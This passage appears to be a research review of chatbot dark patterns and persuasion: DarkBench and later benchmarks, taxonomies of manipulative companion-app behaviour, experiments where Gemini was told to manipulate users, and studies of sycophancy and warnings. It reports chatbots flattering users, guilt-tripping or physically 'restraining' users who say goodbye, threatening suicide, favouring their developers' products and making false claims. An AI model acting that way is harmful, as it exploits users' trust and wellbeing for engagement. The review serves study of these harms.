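- Anthropomorphization gives the impression that the chatbot is a person, for instance by describing how it copes with stress.
- Harmful generation produces dangerous content, such as an essay by an imaginary doctor recommending starvation diets.
- Sneaking changes the meaning of a text that the user only wanted summarised or rephrased.

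The researchers wrote a description and some example prompts for each category, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, ending up with 660 prompts. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models from five companies and collected 9,240 replies. Three LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) marked which patterns each reply contained.

In the main results, the average rate is 48%, and individual models range from 30% to 61%. The table shows the average of the published rates for each developer's models.

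| Category | Anthropic (4 models) | Google (3) | OpenAI (4) | Mistral (2) | Meta (1) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 79% | 93% | 64% | 84% | 90% | 79% |
| User retention | 64% | 84% | 80% | 79% | 97% | 77% |
| Harmful generation | 23% | 46% | 76% | 86% | 68% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | 10% | 47% | 33% | 63% | 60% | 35% |
| Brand bias | 19% | 32% | 52% | 5% | 26% | 29% |
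| Sycophancy | 3% | 12% | 15% | 28% | 24% | 13% |
| Average | 33% | 52% | 53% | 57% | 61% | 48% |

The 48% average depends heavily on the judge. The paper's main results are identical to those its appendix gives for GPT-4o alone, the strictest of the three. The average was 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rates for harmful generation were similar across judges (50% to 56%), but rates for sneaking ranged from 49% to 79%.

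Three people also labelled 1,680 replies. Their agreement with the judges was almost perfect on harmful generation (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90) but much lower on sneaking, the most common pattern (0.42 to 0.56). The ranking of developers is more reliable than the percentages, because all three judges, including those made by Google and OpenAI, gave the four Claude models the lowest averages.

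Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test can't distinguish a model that was trained to do this from one that does it because it learned more about its own family of models than about competitors.

### More categories, languages and turns

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues), presented at an AI conference in 2026, extended the benchmark to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, tested nearly 40 models, and added four categories to make ten. "Asymmetry abuse" means exploiting a user's admitted ignorance to steer her towards a choice that benefits someone else. "Substantive evasion" means dodging a difficult question while appearing to answer it.

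The other two apply only to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In "credibility hijacking", the steps make the answer look more reliable than it is, and in "sophistry", they contain misleading logic.

Three LLM judges voted on each reply, so the result did not depend on a single judge. But Liu and colleagues excluded safety refusals, which can make a cautious model look bad. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, fulfils 10 and gives harmless answers to the other 10. The share it fulfils is 10% if refusals are counted and 50% if they are excluded.

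The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. The drop from 48% is not evidence that chatbots improved, because the prompts, judges and rules had all changed. User retention was again very common (72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English), while anthropomorphization fell to 4.2% and 2.1%.

Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had the lowest averages, 17.9% in Chinese and 11.7% in English. The English figure looks wrong, because the model's eight category rates average about 17%. The other Claude 4 entries have the same problem. Opus 4 would still rank first after a correction.

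Liu and colleagues also conclude that models from Chinese developers generally behave better in Chinese than in English, but the effect seems to vary too much between models for a general rule. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern, with 29.7% in Chinese and 37.0% in English. But Qwen3-8B scored almost the same in both (31.6% and 32.2%), and GLM-4-9B did slightly better in English.

Both benchmarks score a single reply, so they miss chatbots that behave well at first and give in later. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations of up to six turns in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and each of ten models played the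 chatbot in every scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged all 48,540 conversations.

In one conversation, the simulated user complained that her sister had responded to her work stress with unwanted advice. She asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood her better than her sister did. At first the model distinguished its replies from human understanding. When she pressed, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It also told her that it lacked human empathy, so a chatbot can disclose what it is and still present itself as better than a relative.

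These October 2026 results cover much newer models than DarkBench does. On the measures of harmful behaviour, the models avoided the behaviour in 53.1% of conversations, with rates from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They did worse on emotional dependence, where the average was 35.0% and the best result was Claude Sonnet 5's 59.7%.

The models avoided encouraging the user to continue or come back in only 1 of the 60 conversations that tested for it (1.7%), and avoided pet names and endearments in 8 of 60 (13.3%). These samples are small, and the first measure may also be too strict, since a chatbot that helps someone prepare for an interview could reasonably ask to hear how it went.

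The chatbots less often gave simulated teenagers emotional support without also encouraging dependence, for instance by professing affection. The gap was 20 percentage points, or six conversations, with 30 conversations in each age group. This justifies a larger test, but is not yet strong evidence that chatbots treat teenagers worse.

A panel of outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. However, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and another model from its family, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the two best overall scores. The judge could still have a small bias towards its own family despite its overall agreement with the experts.

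### Starting from the older lists

Joshi and colleagues began with the dark patterns that researchers had already named. They did this work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. They collected patterns from studies of websites, games, social media, robots and virtual reality, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. Then they worked out what form each might take, looked for examples in current products and grouped the patterns by theme. Their taxonomy, published in May 2026, has 37 patterns in five areas:

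- Data and memory exploitation gets users to reveal or leave behind more than they intended. When a tester wanted to tell Meta AI a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although people at chatbot companies may read users' chats.
- Informationally misleading design misrepresents the chatbot or what it says. Replika, a companion app, advertises a companion that "truly cares".
- Compromised autonomy keeps people engaged for longer than they meant to be. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for continuing the chat and only faint text for the alternative.
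- False social and emotional connection exploits users' feelings for the chatbot. An app called Cute AI pleads with users to stay and chat, and not to "leave cruelly".
- Coercive monetisation pushes people to pay. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that she could not open without upgrading.

DarkBench does not test the screens around the chatbot, where several of these examples appear. Kran and colleagues compared their categories with 16 types on Brignull's list and found no equivalent for nine of them, including preselected options and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. They described all nine as matters of interface design. A company that replaces its cancellation page with a chatbot, as in Dana's case, makes cancelling part of the conversation.

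Joshi and colleagues did not find all 37 patterns in use. They had no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments or charge them to keep a chatbot's memories of them. Some of their examples are also weak. When ChatGPT and Claude responded to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, they counted this as "Privacy Zuckering". Anyone giving advice about furniture would need that information, and they accept that such questions can be helpful.

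They also argue that dark patterns may emerge from a chatbot's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive. Further training does not always remove unwanted behaviour, so a pattern may persist even when the company tries to stop it. But platforms differ in which patterns they show, and Joshi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that design choices often underlie them.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

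Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe dark patterns that build up over weeks or months, whereas most older ones work at a single moment, such as a checkout. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot at ages 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used companion apps, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

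Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to benefit the product at the user's expense. They found three groups of behaviour.

The first creates a false sense of intimacy, for example by escalating the relationship or insisting that the chatbot is real. One companion chatbot more or less proposed marriage during an imaginary trip to a playground.

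The second group fosters dependence. A student told his AI companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It said it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked why it worried about that. A woman said her companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved him.

The third violates the user's boundaries through jealousy, unwanted sexual content or threats. When one woman tried to leave, her companion threatened to kill itself, which left her afraid to try another such relationship.

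That last case shows how hard it is to tell whose interest a pattern serves. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The threat may have come from the role this user wrote, from the model's training on fiction, or from a company's wish to keep its customers. Chat histories can't show which of these explanations is right.

The interviews are good evidence that such behaviour occurs across different products. They can't show how common it is, because the researchers recruited people through online communities and contacted some who had already posted about their experiences.

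### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) criticised DarkBench for relying on a language model's judgement and leaving users out. Such a benchmark can find patterns that no user would recognise or object to. For their own study, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, they drew up five categories and eleven subcategories from earlier research and reports of real incidents. They then showed 34 participants one scenario for each subcategory, with two possible chatbot replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral.

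Participants readily noticed replies that broke strong social norms, such as sexual role-play or a chatbot posing as an authority. They also noticed commercial bias, intrusive questions and unjustified agreement. They often missed flattery, politeness and overly long replies, or considered them normal for a chatbot, and did so more often when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

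Most users resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some blamed the companies and developers for it, some the model and some the users, while many thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. If users divide the blame like this, complaints to the company will probably understate the problem.

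The participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, an advantage that ordinary users lack. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 people in live conversations about planning a trip and preparing a presentation. The chatbot's script included five of DarkBench's six categories, all except user retention. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of those with a dark pattern.

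People flagged only 4.0% of the sycophantic messages and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77.0% of those cases. Warning people when a pattern appeared reduced compliance across all patterns from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not lead them to flag more messages. The experiment does not show how much influence the patterns had, because every group talked to a chatbot that used them. Some participants may have followed its advice simply because it seemed useful.

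### Old patterns, new ones and doubtful ones

A dark pattern serves the provider against the user's interests. Some of these categories are older patterns in a new form, some are new, and others may not be dark patterns by that definition.

| Behaviour | Closest older pattern | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Making a user feel guilty for leaving | Confirmshaming | Old, in a new form |
| Recommending the developer's own products | Disguised advertising | Old, in a new form |
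| Falsely promising to keep a secret | Misleading privacy assurances | Old, in a new form |
| Ending each reply with a teaser | Infinite scrolling | Old, in a new form |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | None close | New |
| Asking for care and reassurance over months | Confirmshaming, but only in part | New |
| Answering a lonely person warmly | None | Doubtful |
| Changing the meaning of a user's text | Sneaking, mostly in name | Doubtful |
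| Inventing facts | None | Doubtful |
| Writing harmful content on request | None | Doubtful |

The first four work much as they did on websites, and an investigator can still identify what the chatbot is doing and how the company benefits from it.

Sycophancy is a new dark pattern because a web page could flatter its visitors but could not agree with each one's opinions. Requests for care are new to the catalogues of dark patterns, but not to captology. Fogg had listed apparent emotions and social roles among the features that lead people to treat a computer as a social actor. A companion chatbot that asks for reassurance every morning combines these features with a memory of the relationship.

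Harmful generation is the hardest category to defend as a dark pattern. If a user asks for an essay in favour of starvation diets and the chatbot writes one, it has done what the user wanted. The essay could hurt the user or other readers, but it doesn't steer the user towards a choice that benefits the company. Kran and colleagues include the category because harmful generation is dangerous and has no benefits. That is a good reason to test for it, but being dangerous doesn't make something a dark pattern, and this also applies to the seizure-inducing graphics on Conti and Sobiesk's list.

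Including harmful generation affects DarkBench's results. Without it, the overall average hardly changes (47% instead of 48%), but Mistral's average falls from 57% to about 52%, and its models then do better than Google's. A company could also improve its score by teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests, even if its chatbot still tried to keep lonely users talking.

Invented facts raise a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues include them because a chatbot presents them confidently, but an error that helps nobody is just a fault. An invented claim that a rival product is unsafe would be different because it serves a company's interest. The two categories for reasoning models also need a distinction between bad reasoning and reasoning that steers the user.

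"Sneaking" means something different in DarkBench than it does on a shopping site, where it can mean adding an unwanted item to the bill. A typical DarkBench prompt for this category asks the model to correct the grammar of a claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete. A model that softens the claim has ignored its instructions, which is annoying, but the user can read the new sentence, and it is unclear what the company gains. This may explain why people and LLM judges agreed so poorly about the category.

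DarkBench's measure of user retention is doubtful because its prompts come from people who ask for company or comfort, and someone who has had an awful day may need a kind reply. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) offers a better taxonomy, which separates signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging, from actual harm to a person's life or relationships. It does not treat attachment to a chatbot as harmful in itself.

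Having the user try to leave would test retention more clearly. Kran and colleagues left confirmshaming out of DarkBench because they thought chatbots rarely used it, but later work found that companion apps often use it when users say goodbye. Dana's chatbot could therefore score well on DarkBench and still plead with her when she cancels.

### Why a benchmark rate is not a prevalence

The 2019 crawl started with popular shopping websites, whether or not they looked suspicious, so its figure of 11.1% estimates how many such sites had a dark pattern that the crawler could detect. DarkBench's 48% is the rate at which models showed dark patterns in response to prompts written to draw them out. Nobody knows how often real users send similar prompts, so the 48% doesn't estimate how common dark patterns are in ordinary chatbot use.

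An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model gives a clingy reply to 80% of messages from lonely people who want company, and to 1% of all other messages. A benchmark made up only of lonely messages will give it a rate of 80%. The rate in actual use depends on who is using it:

| Where people use the model | Share of lonely messages | Calculation | Clingy replies |
|---|---|---|---|
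| Benchmark | 100% | 1.00 × 80% | 80% |
| General assistant | 2% | 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% | 2.6% |
| Companion app | 30% | 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 1% | 24.7% |

The same caution applies to ImpactBench, whose simulated users were instructed to make the chatbot fail. In a small test, removing those instructions reduced the failures the judge detected from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pressure from the simulated users may therefore matter less than the choice of scenario, but the scenarios still come from a list of things that might go wrong.

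DarkBench's results support the claim that many models will use dark patterns if a user gives them the opportunity. This is narrower than the claim by Poonsiriwong and colleagues that benchmarks show such behaviour to be "common", for which they cite DarkBench's finding of dark patterns in about half of conversations. The benchmark is also useful for comparing models, since they all receive the same prompts, and a developer can use it to check whether a new version behaves worse than the last one.

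To estimate how common dark patterns are in a chatbot product, researchers would need a random sample of its real conversations. Testing the underlying model is not enough, because companies add private instructions and many chatbots remember earlier chats. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates the design and features of companion apps, which is closer to what users encounter, but the companies hold most of the conversations. Chats that users volunteer are easier to obtain, though people may withhold the most intimate ones.

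Researchers would also have to choose between sampling conversations and sampling users. A sample of conversations gives more weight to people who chat the most, while a sample of users shows how many people ever encounter a pattern. Because a chatbot might target only a few susceptible people, researchers could oversample people who seem vulnerable and then adjust for this when calculating the overall rate. To study relationship-based patterns, they would need to follow consenting users for months.

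A judge that works well on a benchmark can greatly overestimate how often a behaviour occurs when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 real conversations contain a guilt trip. A judge that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 will flag 585 conversations, 495 of them wrongly. The estimated rate will be almost 6% when the true rate is 1%. Researchers can correct the estimate by having people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations. The unflagged sample would have to be large, since only 10 of those 9,415 conversations would contain a guilt trip.

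## Experiments on people who talk to AI models, 2024 to 2026

To find out whether a chatbot's guilt trips work, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or something else, and compare what they think and do afterwards. Even a perfect count of the guilt trips in a company's chat logs would not show their effect.

### Nine experiments on one model

The broadest of these studies came from Google DeepMind in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran the same basic experiment nine times, on three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). The experiments had 10,101 participants, and the chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro.

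Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A policy question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they rated their preference between two supplements. About a third of them then turned over six cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side. Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative cues with half of these people, while for the other half it was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone.

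Everyone then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. The first was a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. In the second, they could use part of a small bonus payment, for example to donate to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The study has two main measures. Propensity is the share of Gemini's replies that contained at least one of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, doubt about other sources of information, doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Efficacy is how much more likely people were to change their minds or act after talking to Gemini than after reading the cards.

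An LLM judge found cues in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when the instructions gave only the hidden goal. These figures cover only the policy experiments, because the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. On the difficult examples, experts agreed only slightly with the judge and not at all with ordinary raters. The difference between the two conditions is probably real, but neither percentage is exact.

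The table shows efficacy as simple percentages calculated from the paper's counts. People "strengthened" a view if they were undecided or already leaned toward the side the chatbot or cards supported, and then moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They "switched" if they began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to use cues |
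|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
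| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

### The cards and the cues

Gemini clearly beat the cards on finance and policy, except in policy donations and requests for a financial adviser, where the differences were not statistically significant. On health, Gemini beat the cards only at getting people to switch, and only when it was instructed to use cues. With the hidden goal alone, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

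The paper reports these results as odds ratios. If 49 people in 100 switch, the odds are 49 to 51, or 0.96. If 31 switch, the odds are 31 to 69, or 0.45. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. The largest ratio is 4.8, for strengthened views on finance. Akbulut and colleagues describe Gemini as most effective in that domain.

Fogg's rule against comparing different media is a good reason for caution here. A conversation differs from a set of cards in length and wording, and it can answer the reader's objections. The cards also differed between topics, claiming to summarise web searches on policy, analysts' opinions on finance and focus groups' reviews on health. The finance cards strengthened only 17% of people's views, so almost any alternative would have compared well with them. Gemini strengthened a smaller share of views on finance than on policy. Akbulut and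 colleagues accept that the strength of the cards may explain part of the difference between topics.

The two versions of Gemini make a much better comparison. Both used the same model, hidden goal and form of conversation, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the cues. The versions may also have differed in their instructions, because the paper mentions the ban on inventing information only for the version without the cues.

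On policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. A modest benefit from the cues is still quite possible, since the difference in switching was about 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

On finance, the instruction to use cues raised the share of strengthened views from 42% to 49%. On health, it raised the rate of switching by 14 points and the rate of strengthened preferences by 9, the clearest sign in the study that such instructions can work. But nobody counted the cues in the health conversations, so the cues may not be the reason. Participants found the version not told to use cues less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, against 3.3) and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made Gemini cautious about health and left it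 repeating what its instructions contained. The instruction to use cues may have worked by giving it more material.

The study's conclusion that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy therefore rests on its results for policy, where the researchers measured both. The conclusion is still important, because a developer that cut its model's manipulative cues by two-thirds could not assume that the model had become less persuasive.

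### Single cues and different countries

Akbulut and colleagues also compared how often people changed their minds in conversations with and without particular cues. People moved towards Gemini's side less often when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when it contained attacks on an out-group or doubts about other sources of information.

These correlations don't establish that guilt trips backfire. Gemini chose when to use each cue and may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the correlations would reflect who was hard to persuade. Measuring the effect of guilt would require assigning it to people at random. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

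Results also differed between countries on all four outcomes in all three subjects. People in India were more likely to sign, donate or pay on policy and health, although they strengthened their views less often. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 were significant. Britain and the United States were more alike. According to the paper's text, nine of the 14 differences between them were non-significant, but its table lists only 12 comparisons, seven of them non-significant.

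These tests pooled the people who read cards with those who talked to Gemini. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiment as a whole, perhaps because they felt differently about petitions or small bonuses. They do not show that the chatbot affected Indian participants differently. The finding is a good reason to test in more than one country, which few other studies have done.

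### When the user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) varied only how a chatbot answers people who say goodbye. This is close to the experiment that Fogg's rule suggests for Dana's case.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye is a sign that the user is about to leave, and the software can respond to it by trying to keep her there.

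Next they audited six companion apps. For each app, GPT-4o played the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is an average that excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The rate across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31.2%. A language model wrote the conversations leading up to the goodbyes, which are described in the abstract as "real farewells".

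The most common type of manipulative reply, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which many people would also say to a departing friend. About one in eight used the language of physical restraint, which is harder to excuse, although some apps offer role-play with possessive characters whom users choose for that reason. The audit can't show whether a company intended these replies or the model learned them from fiction. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

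In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

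| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs, and claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

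All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is large mainly because people who got the neutral farewell sent hardly any messages. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the replies provoked. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Of the people who wrote back to a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Their politeness is some evidence that people apply social rules to chatbots, although the experiment did not compare Jessie with a human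 partner.

The reply closest to Dana's, in which Jessie begs, worked least well and provoked one of the strongest reactions against the app. A company that tested both would probably drop the begging and keep the teaser, which kept people longest. Those who read the teaser rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more likely than the control group to want to quit, warn others or see the company sued. Strahilevitz had found the same pattern in web forms, where mild dark patterns changed many decisions without making people angry.

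Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues found that the teaser worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but they did not make the same comparison for begging, and neither chat was long enough to form a relationship. The participants also were not trying to cancel a subscription, where paying for another month might be a more serious loss than a minute and a half of extra chat.

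### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy, which Akbulut and colleagues did not include in their eight cues, can also change what people think of themselves and of others. Cheng and colleagues studied this in March 2026 using advice about personal conflicts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

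Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version took their side about as readily as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The result supports the worry that training on users' approval rewards replies that may be bad for them.

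Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, found larger effects using imagined conflicts in which a crowd had already judged the participant's side to be wrong. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to people's judgements, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

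The experiments had no neutral chatbot because the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live conversations, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because they came with an outside verdict, though only from a Reddit forum.

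Fogg and Nass's 1997 study tested only praise, but a modern chatbot can also adopt the user's opinions. Sun and Wang (2026) varied the two independently in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, which cites the 1997 study as evidence that a computer's compliments can please people much as a person's do. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Each version was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and either came to agree with the user or kept giving both sides.

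Praise made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with greater trust. Agreement reduced users' irritation and fault-finding. Combining the two, however, made the chatbot seem less genuine. A complimentary chatbot scored 3.55 out of 7 for authenticity when it adopted the user's opinion and 4.03 when it presented both sides. A neutral chatbot scored higher when it agreed (4.09) than when it presented both sides (3.71).

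If this holds up, people find sycophancy most convincing when it comes without compliments. A developer could remove the gushing praise that users complain about and leave a chatbot that still agrees with everyone, but in a neutral tone. The evidence is thin, though. The interaction was only just significant (p = .033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary version 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The conversations lasted 5.8 minutes on average, and attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

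Sun and Wang measured what people thought of the chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues also measured what people thought of themselves. One opinion does not always follow from the other, since Fogg and Nass's players knew that the praise meant nothing and still rated their own performance higher.

### Facts persuade more than personal tailoring

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the strategy in the model's instructions. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

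Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. The models could draw on people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions on details such as age, gender and party. This kind of tailoring is weaker than the "persuasion profiling" that Fogg described to the FTC in 2006, which would record what had worked on each person and use it again. A single conversation can't test that, so the result doesn't refute his warning.

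Across the different strategies, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have added to persuasion, since telling a Llama model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive.

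Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies. Without these limits, AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the AI's replies were as short and slow as a debater's, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

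The comparison between the fast and slow AI comes close to following Fogg's rule. It shows that some combination of length, speed and number of claims matters, but it can't separate their effects because all three changed together. Still, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than either the number of words or the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed the false claims they read, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that it had lied.

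This is a serious problem for cue counting. A chatbot could make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, a third of them false, and score zero for propensity because it never used guilt, fear or urgency. It could also be more persuasive than one that used all three. If the two versions of Gemini both relied mostly on arguments, that might help explain why they did equally well on policy. Akbulut and colleagues did not publish a count of claims that would settle the question.

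Giving people a lot of information is not manipulative in itself. A chatbot that gives 37 true and relevant facts about a policy may be a good example of rational persuasion. If it knows that some of its claims are false, it is deceiving people. If they are all true but it leaves out the cost of the policy, it is more like the chatbot that argued for the tram. It may also make claims faster than anyone can weigh them, which could degrade a person's reasoning even if they are all true.

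Counting cues or measuring changed opinions doesn't capture any of these differences. Evaluators would also need to check whether the chatbot's claims are true and what they omit. They could give one group more time, or a list of the strongest objections, and see whether people still agree with the chatbot.

### Whether warnings help

Software might spot manipulation or false claims for people who can't do so themselves. In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a separate program that monitors a conversation and uses an animated dog to alert the user to dark patterns. They compared five groups of participants. One group had no help, two learned about dark patterns beforehand (a technique called prebunking), and two received a warning whenever the program detected a dark pattern. In each pair, one group only had to read the message, while the other had to write a response.

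Only the simple warning during the conversation had a significant effect, cutting the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed by 18 percentage points. When people were required to respond, the share fell by about 9 points, which was not significantly different from the results with no help or with the simple warning. Having to respond may have distracted or annoyed people, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

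The surveys of dark patterns on websites had left open whether teaching people about a trick protects them from it, and prebunking did not clearly protect people here. People who were better at resisting misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages but did not follow significantly fewer recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

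Recognising a trick and resisting it seem to be separate skills, and a well-timed prompt may help people resist a trick even when it doesn't make them better at recognising one. But a warning can also make people suspicious of good advice, and the 18-point drop covers only recommendations that came with a dark pattern. A fair test would also count how much sound advice people rejected, and it would have to run for weeks, because people learn to ignore frequent alerts.

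### Paid volunteers and small stakes

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers, which probably makes the political effects look larger than they would be outside the experiments. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for nine minutes on average. Few voters would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about transport policy. A chatbot that can move opinions by ten points in a conversation does little for a campaign if almost nobody talks to it.

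The effects of one conversation also fade. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the same study, participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, and the AI raised more than professional fundraisers did. When participants got another chance to donate four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI were not detectably more generous.

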